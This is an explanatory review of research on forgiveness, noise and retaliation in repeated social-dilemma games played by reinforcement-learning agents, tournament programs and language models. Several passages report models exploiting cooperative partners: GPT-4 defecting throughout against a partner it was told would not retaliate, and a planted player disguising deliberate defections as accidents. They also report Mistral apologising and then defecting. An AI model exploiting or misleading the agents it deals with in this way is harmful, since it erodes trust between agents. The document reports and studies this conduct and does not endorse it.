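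Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of neural networks in two ways. Networks rewarded only for their own catch learned to be greedy, and networks rewarded for both agents' catches learned to leave the young fish alone. The finished agent uses a cooperative network while its rewards so far are above a threshold, and a selfish one when they fall below it. It sets the threshold for each moment of the game by simulating a batch of games with a cooperative partner and a batch with a selfish one. It uses a low percentile of the cooperative results so that ordinary bad luck doesn't trigger punishment. In Fishery these agents cooperated with cooperative partners and with each other, and they soon stopped selfish partners from fully exploiting them.

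The rule failed in a risky version of the video game Pong. In the ordinary version, a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the pair does best when nobody scores. In the risky version, the opponent loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The average loss is the same, but most selfish shots do no visible harm. For comparison, Peysakhovich and Lerer tested an agent that watches its partner's actions, estimates how much the partner gains from each uncooperative one, and punishes once the total is large enough.

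| Agent | Partner's gain from cooperating, ordinary Pong | Partner's gain from cooperating, risky Pong | Shortfall against a selfish player, ordinary Pong | Shortfall against a selfish player, risky Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −12.3 | −12.8 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Judges by rewards | 3.3 | −5.7 | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| Judges by actions | 2.6 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 3.1 |

The shortfall is how many fewer points the agent gets against a selfish player than another selfish player would. In ordinary Pong, the two conditional agents are about equally good. In risky Pong, a partner does better by exploiting the agent that judges by rewards than by cooperating with it, because 1,000 time steps are too few for the losses to show up reliably in that agent's average reward. The agent that judges by actions still deters selfish play, although two copies of it average −3.6 points, compared with −0.2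 for two copies of the agent that judges by rewards. The agent that judges by actions also has to see its partner's actions, which is impossible in Fishery.

Reinforcement learning produced this agent's selfish and cooperative networks, but Peysakhovich and Lerer wrote the rule for when to punish and when to forgive. Their results show that such a rule works with trained networks, but not that a learner would find one by itself.

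### Language models and the missing test

Searches of preprints found no direct test in which language models play a prisoner's dilemma while the experimenter randomly misreports the partner's moves, though one may exist elsewhere. Several experiments come close. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) includes noise, but the errors change the moves themselves rather than the reports of them. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* kept a player who moved at random in one of its tournaments. In that tournament, OpenAI's models cooperated 23.4 per cent of the time after being exploited, up from 15.5 per cent in less noisy play, and Gemini's rate rose from 3.4 to 11.0 per cent. However, the other players saw the random player's actual moves.

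In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents play a donation game, in which one player pays a cost c to give another a benefit b, and learn about each other's conduct through gossip. The paper proves that cooperation can be stable in an endless game if players value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one and base their behaviour on the gossip. In its example, recipients report donors' actions truthfully, so the example doesn't cover an honest player who passes on a mistake.

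In a direct test, an experimenter who changed the partner's move would also have to change the scores or leave them out. Akata and colleagues' prompts listed both moves and both scores for every past round. If the experimenter changed only the partner's move, the prompt would show that the model cooperated, its partner defected, and the model scored 3 points, which the rules make impossible.

The traces above can't fill the gap either, because a memory-one strategy stops using the disputed round as soon as the next one is over. If a language model gets the full history with every prompt, the false defection stays there for the rest of the game, and nobody has measured how much weight the model would give it.

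### Reversed choices in a stag hunt

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the public record of agents' choices is unreliable. They used a stag hunt, in which each player chooses Stag or Hare. In their main setting, five agents play, and the hunt succeeds if at least three choose Stag. Players who choose Stag get 4 points if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while those who choose Hare always get 2.

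In a stag hunt, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects enough others to cooperate by choosing Stag does best by choosing it too. No player can gain by exploiting those who cooperate, so the only reason not to choose Stag is doubt about whether enough others will.

Each group consisted of copies of one of seven models: DeepSeek v3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 or Llama 3.1 8B. Games lasted one, two or four rounds. The agents spoke in a fixed order, each giving a choice, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. At the start of a game, the program secretly picked some agents, then reversed every choice they made. It also had the model write a new reason to fit the reversed choice, and the other agents saw only this altered version.

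The hunt succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time with one of the five agents affected, and 12.3 per cent of the time with four affected. Most of that fall came from the reversals themselves rather than from changes in what the agents chose. The hunt needs three agents to play Stag, so if all five choose it, the hunt still succeeds when two choices are reversed but fails when three or four are. When Liu and colleagues counted the original choices instead, success fell only from 97.2 to 77.8 per cent. With four agents affected, the remaining agent earned an average of 1.44 points a round, and would have earned 3.03 if the program had carried out everyone's original choices.

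The agents responded to the record they read. An unaffected agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when the record showed only Stag choices than when it showed none. The false public record predicted unaffected agents' choices better than the hidden true record did when three or four agents were affected, but worse when one or two were.

Still, this set-up is closer to an execution error that strikes the same agents in every round than to a misperception. The program carried out the reversed choices and paid the players accordingly, and all the agents read the same transcript, so their histories never conflicted. The main setting also had no comparison group without reversals, so the 77.8 per cent can't be compared with the rate at which agents would have chosen Stag in an undisturbed game. The prompt told the agents to help the group coordinate and to consider whether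 they trusted the others' reports, which is a milder hint than a warning about errors but more than most prisoner's dilemma prompts contain.

Liu and colleagues also tested random errors with three of the models, replacing an affected agent's choice with a coin toss instead of always reversing it. Success in the first round was 82.2 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent under constant reversal, but by the third round there was no difference. The early advantage is unsurprising, since a coin toss leaves the original choice in place half the time.

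### Erasing part of the record

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 workshop paper, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues altered what an agent could read about its own game. They used the usual payoffs and had GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview play 20 rounds against an opponent that always defects. After 14 rounds, they left the history unchanged, removed the opponent's defections from it, or cut it to the last three or seven rounds. Half of the agents had never had any history in their prompts. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, from the first 14 rounds to the last six.

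| Change to the history after round 14 | Agents with a history | Agents without a history |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −4.2 | −6.0 |
| Only the last three rounds kept | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Only the last seven rounds kept | −9.2 | −4.9 |

The right-hand column shows roughly how noisy these results are. The agents in it had no history to alter, so the four treatments were identical for them, yet the changes range from −0.7 to −6.0. The figures in the left-hand column are spread about as widely, and each figure in the table comes from only 24 games. Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence of defection deepened the collapse of cooperation, but among agents with a history, cooperation fell least when the researchers erased that evidence and most when they changed nothing.

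The choice of opponent also limits what the experiment can show about forgiveness. The opponent kept defecting after the history changed, so an agent that returned to cooperation would have scored 0 each time. Shortening the record barely changed its content, because the last three rounds against such an opponent look just like the previous eleven. The experiment also differs from misperception in that it removed real defections from the record instead of adding a false one.

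Two findings still matter for a future test. All the agents with a history cooperated in the first round. After seeing one defection, no more than 4 per cent of them cooperated in the second round, in the two conditions for which the paper gives figures. A single false entry could therefore greatly reduce cooperation, at least with these models and this prompt.

The other finding concerns agents that had to write reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt when the history changed. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among these agents and by 2.7 among those that didn't write reflections. The gap was 5 points even when the history stayed intact, so erased evidence doesn't explain all of it. It was widest, at 8.5 points, when the experimenters had removed the opponent's defections. Given the noise, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that an accusation can remain in an agent's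 notes after the evidence for it has been removed from the history. If so, correcting a misread move in the history might not be enough to end the dispute.

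## Telling an accident from a deliberate defection

After an execution error, only the player who made it knows that the defection was an accident, and the partner has to estimate how likely that is. One defection is rarely enough to tell, but it changes the odds by an amount that can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

### What one defection shows

Suppose Alice and Bob have been cooperating, and Bob thinks there is a probability h that Alice has turned hostile, meaning that she now intends to defect in every round. Otherwise she still intends to cooperate. A hostile Alice defects with probability 1 − ε and a friendly one with probability ε, so once Bob has seen a defection,

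P(hostile | defection) = h(1 − ε) / [h(1 − ε) + (1 − h)ε].

With h = 1 per cent and ε = 0.1, the probability that Alice is hostile, given that she defected, is 0.009/0.108, or 8.3 per cent. It would be 9.2 per cent if a hostile player's own moves never went wrong. At ε = 0.01 it is 50 per cent. At ε = 0 a friendly player never defects, so Bob can be certain that Alice is hostile.

Each further defection multiplies the odds that Alice is hostile by (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the error rate. This factor is 9 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. The table shows the probability that Alice is hostile, starting from 1 per cent.

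| Error rate | After one defection | After two in a row | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A cooperative move divides the odds by the same number, so a defection followed by cooperation returns Bob's estimate to its starting value. His conclusion also depends heavily on that starting value. If he had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Alice was hostile, one defection at ε = 0.1 would have raised his estimate to 50 per cent.

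The figures for two and three defections assume that Bob keeps cooperating while he watches. If he retaliates and Alice plays tit-for-tat, she will defect in reply, so that defection isn't evidence of hostility. Retaliating early therefore makes it harder to tell whether the original defection was an accident.

### When retaliation is worth it

Whether Bob should retaliate also depends on how many points he loses if he is wrong. Suppose ten rounds remain, no more errors occur, and Alice plays tit-for-tat if she is friendly. If she is friendly and Bob retaliates, then plays tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting for ten rounds and he scores 25 instead of 30. If she is hostile and he waits one more round, he loses 1 point, because he scores 0 instead of 1 in that round. Retaliating at once is therefore better only if the probability that she is hostile is above 5/6, or 83 per cent. According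 to the table, Bob should wait for a third defection when the error rate is 10 per cent and for a second when it is 1 per cent.

When errors are impossible, he should retaliate after the first defection. So a player who believes errors are impossible is reasonable to punish a single defection at once, even if that belief is false. This doesn't justify the grim strategy of punishing forever, because the calculation assumed that a hostile Alice would keep defecting, and a player can also defect on purpose once and then stop.

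The 83 per cent threshold depends on the length of the feud. If Bob retaliated once, accepted one defection in return and then went back to cooperating, he would lose only 1 point by retaliating against a friendly Alice, and the threshold would be 50 per cent. Mahadew and Shock use 50 per cent as the dividing line between accident and intention, so a player should blame a single defection on noise only if the probability beforehand that the partner meant to cooperate was above 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate. That probability must be above 99 per cent when the error rate is 1 per cent, and above 90 per cent when it is 10 per cent.

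They also give a rule for judging n rounds together. If p is the probability that a cooperative partner still means to cooperate in the next round, the largest number of defections to blame on noise is

k* = ½ [n + ln(pⁿ/(1 − pⁿ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)], rounded down.

With p = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and n = 10, k* is 5, which is surprisingly lax. The rule compares a partner who meant to cooperate in all ten rounds with one who meant to defect in all ten, and five defections are equally unlikely in both cases. Bob's initial trust then determines his conclusion, so a partner who deliberately defects in every other round can appear to be defecting by accident. Mahadew and Shock also derived a version that allows for mixed intentions, which lowers the limit by at most one defection.

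Simulations of 5,000 rounds compared agents that infer intentions with agents that take every move at face value. Against tit-for-tat, the inferring agents did better at most error rates and lost their advantage only at 25 per cent. In self-play, they cooperated more at an error rate of 5 per cent, but between 10 and 15 per cent their mutual cooperation collapsed to a quarter of rounds, about what random moves would produce. When one agent retaliates against an accident, its partner correctly sees the retaliation as intentional. The partner then trusts it less and is quicker to see the next accident as hostile.

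### Waiting for a second defection

Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, is a much simpler way to wait for evidence. If Alice defects by accident in round five, Bob still cooperates in round six, as does Alice, and the accident lowers their combined score by one point.

Two accidents in a row are unusual, but a long game offers many chances for them. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, calculate that at a 10 per cent error rate, two errors in a row have an 84 per cent chance of occurring somewhere in 200 rounds. The chance is 16 per cent for three in a row and 1.8 per cent for four. Two players using tit-for-two-tats can recover even if Alice defects twice in a row by accident. Bob retaliates once, Alice overlooks his single defection, and both cooperate in the next round.

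Au and Nau report results from a 2005 competition with 165 programs, 200-round games and a 10 per cent error rate. The more lenient tit-for-two-tats came 30th with 388.4 points a game, and ordinary tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2. The gap was small partly because leniency loses points against programs that defect deliberately, and the field had many of them. Three entrants had each submitted a team of 20 programs in which 19 gave points to the twentieth and defected against everyone else. Leniency helped against the 105 programs outside these teams. Tit-for-two-tats reached mutual cooperation with them in 55 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent for tit-for-tat, and scored about 2.34 points a round to tit-for-tat's 2.26, calculated from the outcomes that Au and Nau list.

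### Learning the partner's habits

A player can also check whether a defection fits the partner's past behavior. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) studied a player who does this with Bayesian updating over several rounds. Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy, which won the noisy tournaments described earlier, uses a cruder count.

Suppose Bob uses the strategy. He starts by assuming that Alice plays tit-for-tat, and keeps four rules about what she will do next, one for each outcome of the previous round. Once she has responded to an outcome with the same move the last three times it occurred, he treats that response as a firm rule. For example, after a few rounds of mutual cooperation (CC), he has a firm rule that she cooperates after CC.

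If Alice then defects after CC, Bob starts counting violations but keeps choosing his moves as if the rule still held. If she cooperates the next time CC comes up, he attributes the defection to noise and resets the count to zero. If the count rises above a limit, which was four in the best-performing version, he concludes that she has changed and starts learning her behaviour again from scratch.

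To choose a move, he assumes that his rules about Alice will hold for the next 60 rounds and works out which plan would earn him the most. Against a partner who seems to play tit-for-tat, the best plan is to always cooperate.

Bob can spot a partner who starts defecting in every round after fewer than five violations. After Alice's first defection, the previous outcome is CD instead of CC, and he usually needs about three more defections to learn that she defects after CD as well. He loses a point in each round of delay. Au and Nau think this loss is worth accepting because, in their experience, it is hard to get back to cooperation once both players are defecting.

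The competition's organisers did not tell programs when their own moves had gone wrong, an unusual rule that suited the Derived Belief Strategy. If Bob defected by accident, his record still showed cooperation, so Alice's retaliation looked unprovoked to him, and contrite tit-for-tat would fail as it does after a misperception. The Derived Belief Strategy treats the retaliation as another isolated violation and keeps cooperating, which ends the dispute if Alice plays tit-for-tat.

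Au and Nau entered nine versions, and all finished in the top 25. The best came third, behind the leaders of two of the 20-program teams. They also entered a program that learned the partner's habits without separating out noise, and it came around 30th in three runs and around 70th in the other two. The lower ranking supports their explanation, although the programs also differed in other ways.

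The strategy also did well against later competitors, with the highest median score in the tournaments that Harper and colleagues ran with a 5 per cent error rate. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that it came 12th out of 176 when there were no errors. The strategy works best against partners with predictable habits. It can learn fewer firm rules about a generous tit-for-tat player, which forgives at random.

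The documentation of the Axelrod software library, which includes the strategy, suggests lowering the limit on violations when noise increases, even though Bayes' rule implies that a player should demand more evidence when errors are common. A lower limit may help because errors also interrupt a hostile partner's defections, and an accidental cooperation can reset the count.

### Adding up the partner's gains

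In games like Pong, players have no explicit "defect" action, and some uncooperative moves do more harm than others. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) therefore measure how much the partner gains from each uncooperative move. The agent that judged by actions in the Pong comparison followed this rule.

The agent has a cooperative network and a selfish one, trained in the same way as those in the Fishery experiment. When its partner makes a move that the cooperative network wouldn't have made, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations start with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate afterwards. The partner's gain from the move is the difference in its average reward between the two halves, and the agent adds this gain to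 a running total.

The agent cooperates while the total is below a threshold T. Once the total passes T, the agent plays selfishly for k turns, choosing k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1. The agent then resets the total to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. This example uses invented values of T = 3 and α = 1.5. Alice's first defection brings her total gain to 2, which is below T, so Bob ignores it. Her second brings the total to 4, which is above T. Bob's punishment must make her lose more than 1.5 × 4 = 6 points, so he defects for four rounds.

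This total doesn't fall when the partner cooperates, unlike the violation count in the Derived Belief Strategy, so two slips 50 rounds apart bring the same punishment as two in a row. A higher T would let Bob tolerate more slips but also let a dishonest partner take more.

Two players using the rule can also keep punishing each other, because the rule doesn't distinguish punishment from other defections. With these values, Alice passes her threshold after two of Bob's four defections and starts to punish him. Her punishment outlasts his, so he starts punishing her again. Without further errors, they repeat a six-round cycle in which each averages 2 points a round, less than two tit-for-tat players average when they alternate defections. Raising T doesn't help once a punishment has begun, because with these payoffs a full punishment always counts as a gain larger than T.

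Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments had no accidental moves, so this problem had little chance to show up. In Coins, their other test game, two players collect coins on a small board. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Two copies of the agent averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. Against a selfish partner, the agent scored 16 points less than a selfish agent would, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 less.

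A grim agent switched permanently to selfish play as soon as its partner made a move that its own cooperative network wouldn't have made. Two copies playing each other scored only 2 points each, because there are many ways to cooperate in Coins and the agent treated harmless differences as defections. Measuring the partner's gain avoids this problem, because a different but equally cooperative move brings the partner no gain.

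### Defections disguised as accidents

Any rule that overlooks some defections lets a dishonest partner get away with defecting on purpose. The table shows how much such a partner could gain on average if it knew the rule and no real accidents occurred. These averages are calculated from the rules and the usual payoffs, not measured in an experiment.

| Rule | Deliberate defections that escape punishment | Partner's average | Rule-follower's average |
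|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | Every second round | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Derived Belief Strategy | Every third round | 3.67 | 2.00 |
| Total gains, T = 3, 100 rounds | One in the whole game | 3.02 | 2.97 |

Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it never punishes a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting. In Axelrod's second tournament, it lost to TESTER, an entrant that sometimes defected every other move.

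The Derived Belief Strategy would detect that pattern at the fifth defection, because every move after CC would break the rule. A partner that defects in every third round fares better because it cooperates twice after each defection, and the second cooperative move follows CC and resets the count.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's total has no such reset, so a partner gains much less from deliberate defection. It can pass the threshold repeatedly, but each time it loses more from the punishment than it gained by defecting. But a partner that defects only by accident, with a 1 per cent error rate, will slip about five times in 500 rounds, and with T = 3 the rule would punish every second slip. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so partners have no safe pattern of defection to follow, and deliberate defection doesn't raise their payoff as long as g stays within its limit.

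A player could use Bayesian updating to detect deliberate defection by comparing the partner's defection rate with the error rate, but this takes longer when errors are common. Suppose Alice means to defect in a random tenth of the rounds, and Bob initially gives a 1 per cent chance that she is cheating in exactly this way. At a 1 per cent error rate, he reaches even odds after about 28 rounds on average, by which time she has chosen to defect about three times. At a 10 per cent error rate, it takes about 156 rounds and 16 deliberate defections.

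*Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice*, an informal blog post without detailed results, describes language models that forgave accidental defections when the error rate was 10 per cent. A planted player that timed its defections to look like errors did better against these models than one that defected in every round.

### Apologies and compensation

Au and Nau took their idea from a British officer's story of trench warfare. During an informal truce, a salvo of shells landed near the British, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. His apology was convincing because the German soldiers there had kept the peace until then. An apology is evidence of an accident only if players who defect by accident are more likely to apologise than players who defect on purpose.

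*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied apologies between language models. It used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, and always paired a model with a copy of itself. The experimenters set the outcome of a round and told each model what it had supposedly done ("You chose Option A"), so the defections were neither accidents nor the models' own choices. The experiment therefore shows how models behave after an apparently deliberate defection, not whether an apology helps them recognise an accident.

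Each model then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and gave a reason. Both players saw each other's answers and made one final move. Ufeoshi and colleagues varied the payoffs, the outcome and whether the prompt included an earlier round, and collected 8,640 games. The table shows how often each player cooperated after only one had defected and that player had apologised, with no option to pay compensation.

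| Model | Defector cooperated next | Exploited partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, but their partners often defected anyway. After mutual defection, though, both they and their partners cooperated almost every time. Claude is the most useful comparison because it often didn't apologise. When it didn't, it cooperated 41 per cent of the time and its partner 46 per cent. This doesn't prove that apologising increased cooperation, since Claude chose when to apologise.

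Mistral's apologies were a poor indicator of its behaviour. It apologised even when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In the 30 such games without an earlier round in the prompt, both players apologised and then defected.

In a second experiment, with 480 of the games, an apologising model could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. This could in principle deter models from passing off deliberate defections as accidents. With two of the three sets of payoffs, defecting against a cooperator saved a player 2 penalty points, so taking on more than 2 would more than cancel the gain. The next table covers one-sided defections, with 30 games per model.

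| Model | Defectors who paid | Average payment | Both cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 points | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 points | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 points | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 points | 1 of 30 |

Gemini's results look like the best evidence that payment works. Its exploited partners cooperated in all 8 games with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one, although the defector cooperated in all 30. With Claude, mutual cooperation was less common in games with a payment (3 of 14) than in those without one (9 of 16). Mistral's defectors always paid and cooperated 60 per cent of the time, but their partners cooperated only once.

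Some of these failures may come from confusion about the game. Claude sometimes proposed that both players cooperate by choosing Option A, although Option A was defection. The payments were also a smaller sacrifice than they appear, because the adjusted penalties served only as information for the final move and didn't count towards any later score.

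## How prompted language models react to a single defection

The best-known evidence that language models are unforgiving comes from an experiment by Akata and colleagues (preprint 2023; *Nature Human Behaviour* 2025). Five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got 0. One opponent was a program that defected only in round one. GPT-4 cooperated in that round and then defected in the remaining nine.

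The other models played against the same program, and all five also played against one that always cooperated. The table shows how many times each model defected in ten rounds.

| Model | Defections against a constant cooperator | Defections against the program that defects once | Score against the program that defects once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 88 |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 | 1 | 74 |
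| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 72 |

Only GPT-4 cooperated steadily with the program that always cooperated and defected steadily against the one that defected early. Claude 2 defected just as readily against the constant cooperator, so the early defection doesn't explain its play. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 defected only once against the program that had defected against it, although it strangely exploited the constant cooperator. The other two models never retaliated.

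Refusing to forgive also paid. GPT-4 scored 90 points, and would have scored 72 by cooperating throughout. Its partner got 10 instead of 82.

### Changing the prompt

Akata and colleagues reran the game with different letters for the options, a different order, and payoffs in points, dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games and outcomes described in words. They concluded that GPT-4's unforgiving play did not come from any one feature of the prompt. That is mostly right, but in two of the coin versions, GPT-4 and the program cooperated with each other in more than a tenth of the rounds.

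In another version, the experimenters told GPT-4 beforehand that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds and scored 95, the highest possible score against this program. It could evidently use a prediction about its partner, and it used this one to exploit a partner that would never retaliate.

GPT-4 began to cooperate again when the prompt warned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. If it retaliated once and then cooperated to the end, it scored 74 points, 16 fewer than the unforgiving version, while its partner scored 64 more. The journal article doesn't report how soon or how often it cooperated. A control prompt with an equally friendly sentence that didn't mention mistakes would help show whether GPT-4 reconsidered what the defection meant or just took the sentence as a hint that the experimenters wanted it to forgive.

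### What the program's fixed script leaves open

The program's defection in this experiment was scripted, not accidental, and the standard prompt gave GPT-4 no reason to think that moves could go wrong. A player who believes errors are impossible has good reason to retaliate after one defection, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed.

The defection also came in round one, before the partner had any record of cooperation. This could explain why GPT-4 was suspicious in round two, but hardly why it was still defecting in round ten. If GPT-4 had started with a 10 per cent suspicion that its partner was hostile and assumed a 10 per cent error rate, the first defection would have raised the suspicion to 50 per cent, and three cooperative moves would then have lowered it to about 0.1 per cent. By the later rounds, though, GPT-4 had also seen that its partner never retaliated, and each further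 defection earned it 2 extra points, so its moves are consistent with both a grudge and simple exploitation.

Backward induction probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 defected, although it was told that the game would last ten rounds and the argument implies defecting from the start. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a copy of itself, and Akata and colleagues found that it didn't change its behaviour in the last round. When they replaced the fixed ending with a stated probability that the game would end, even a very small one, GPT-4 defected in every round.

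The program is also a poor test of whether a strategy can repair cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift would have looked just as unforgiving here. After scoring 0 it switches to defecting, and then it scores 10 in every round and never switches back. Yet two copies of it recover from an accident after a single round of mutual defection. GPT-4's play against another program that always defected does point to grim. GPT-4 defected in nine of those ten rounds, whereas win-stay, lose-shift would have kept returning to cooperation.

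In a second early study, *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023), copies of GPT-4 played five-round games while pretending to be humans who cared about payoffs, strategy and either fairness or selfishness. The "fair" version cooperated only 2.3 per cent of the time after its partner had exploited it, compared with 99.4 per cent after mutual cooperation, 75 per cent after it had exploited its partner, and 5.7 per cent after mutual defection.

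The 2.3 per cent comes almost entirely from games against the selfish version. When two fair players met, only 1.2 per cent of rounds, about six in 500, had a lone defector. The selfish version usually defected first and kept defecting, so retaliating against it was sensible. The selfish version was slightly more forgiving after being exploited, at 5.2 per cent. Even in 2023, the unforgiving label didn't fit every model. Guo notes that Brookins and DeBacker had found GPT-3.5 more inclined to cooperate than people are.

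### Asking about one situation at a time

A game against a fixed opponent only shows how a model reacts to the situations that come up. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this by asking about each situation directly. In their prompt, they described the usual payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1), labelled the options L and R, and stated that the interaction lasted "several rounds". They then gave the outcome of the previous round and asked for a single letter. They asked each model 50 times about each outcome and 50 times about the opening move.

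The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated. As before, the model's own move comes first in CD and DC.

| Model | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD | Nearest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
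| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Four of the five models, including GPT-4o and Claude, never cooperated immediately after their partner exploited them. After retaliating, Claude always went back to cooperating, whatever its partner had done in the meantime, while GPT-4o never did.

Zero cooperation in 50 trials is compatible with a true cooperation rate of nearly 6 per cent, because a model with a 6 per cent rate would produce no cooperation in about one out of every 22 sets of 50 independent trials. The trials may also not have been independent. Pal and colleagues ran every model except GPT-5 at temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. A model that assigned cooperation a probability of 40 per cent could therefore defect in all 50 trials. Split results such as Llama's 28 out of 50 are also hard to read as probabilities,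 because at temperature zero tiny numerical differences between runs can change the answer when two options are almost equally probable.

### What the inferred rules would do after an accident

Pal and colleagues did not include accidental moves, but their counts can be used in the same Markov chain as the named strategies. The next table gives calculated results, not observed behaviour. It assumes that each model reacts only to the previous round and that the observed frequencies are its true probabilities. The first two columns of figures show what happens after a single accidental defection between two copies of the same rule, with no further errors. The next two are long-run averages with a 1 per cent error rate, and the last assumes no errors.

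| Rule inferred from | Disturbed rounds, counting the accident | Points lost by the pair | Cooperation in self-play | Self-play payoff | A permanent defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 4.1 | 96.3% | 2.96 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 96.1% | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 26.5 | 87.3% | 2.78 | 2.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No end | 1 per round | 74.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 |
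| GPT-4o | No end | 4 per round after the first | 1.5% | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Llama's rule does best because the exploited player sometimes doesn't retaliate after the first defection. Two copies following GPT-5's rule usually go through a few rounds in which only one defects, then one round in which both defect, and after that both cooperate.

Gemini's rule resembles win-stay, lose-shift but takes nearly five times as long to recover. This is because each copy cooperates only 42 per cent of the time after mutual defection, so both cooperate together in about 18 per cent of cases. More often, just one cooperates and is exploited, and the cycle starts again.

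Claude's rule looks far more forgiving than Gemini's but earns less in self-play. After an error, two copies of Claude's rule take turns defecting until another error interrupts the cycle, exactly as two Forgivers do.

The long-run cooperation rates depend heavily on whether the zeros are exact. If Claude really cooperated 6 per cent of the time after being exploited, its long-run cooperation would rise from 74.5 to about 90 per cent, because a feud would have a small chance of ending in each round. If GPT-4o cooperated 6 per cent of the time after each of the three outcomes with a defection, its long-run cooperation would rise from 1.5 to about 25 per cent. So the experiment can't show whether Claude's rule leads to a lasting feud or one that ends after about 17 rounds.

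Forgiveness also has a drawback when the partner defects on purpose. Against Claude's or GPT-5's rule, a player who always defects scores 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, averaging 3, the same as steady cooperation. This helps to explain why Pal and colleagues' results depend on the expected length of the game. In an infinitely long game, all five rules are what they call partners: two copies cooperate fully, and nobody can gain by playing differently against one. When the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, the defector's early 5 raises the average to 3.01. Claude's, GPT-5's and Gemini's rules are then no longer equilibria, but GPT-4o's and Llama's still are.

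GPT-4o's rule passes these tests so easily because they leave out errors, and it cooperates well only until a player makes one. The tournaments that Pal and colleagues ran between the inferred rules also left out errors. Claude's rule won 12 out of 15 tournaments when each rule also played itself, but the models nearly always opened with cooperation and kept cooperating, so the rankings depended largely on occasional opening defections, mostly by Gemini.

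### How one added sentence changes the rule

Pal and colleagues then added single sentences to the prompt. The next table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated after its partner exploited it.

| Gist of the added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Maximise your own points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
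| Maximise points with the other player's welfare in mind | 0 | 40 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Consider fairness | 0 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Collect many points without exploiting anyone | 50 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 4 |
| Be a saint | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

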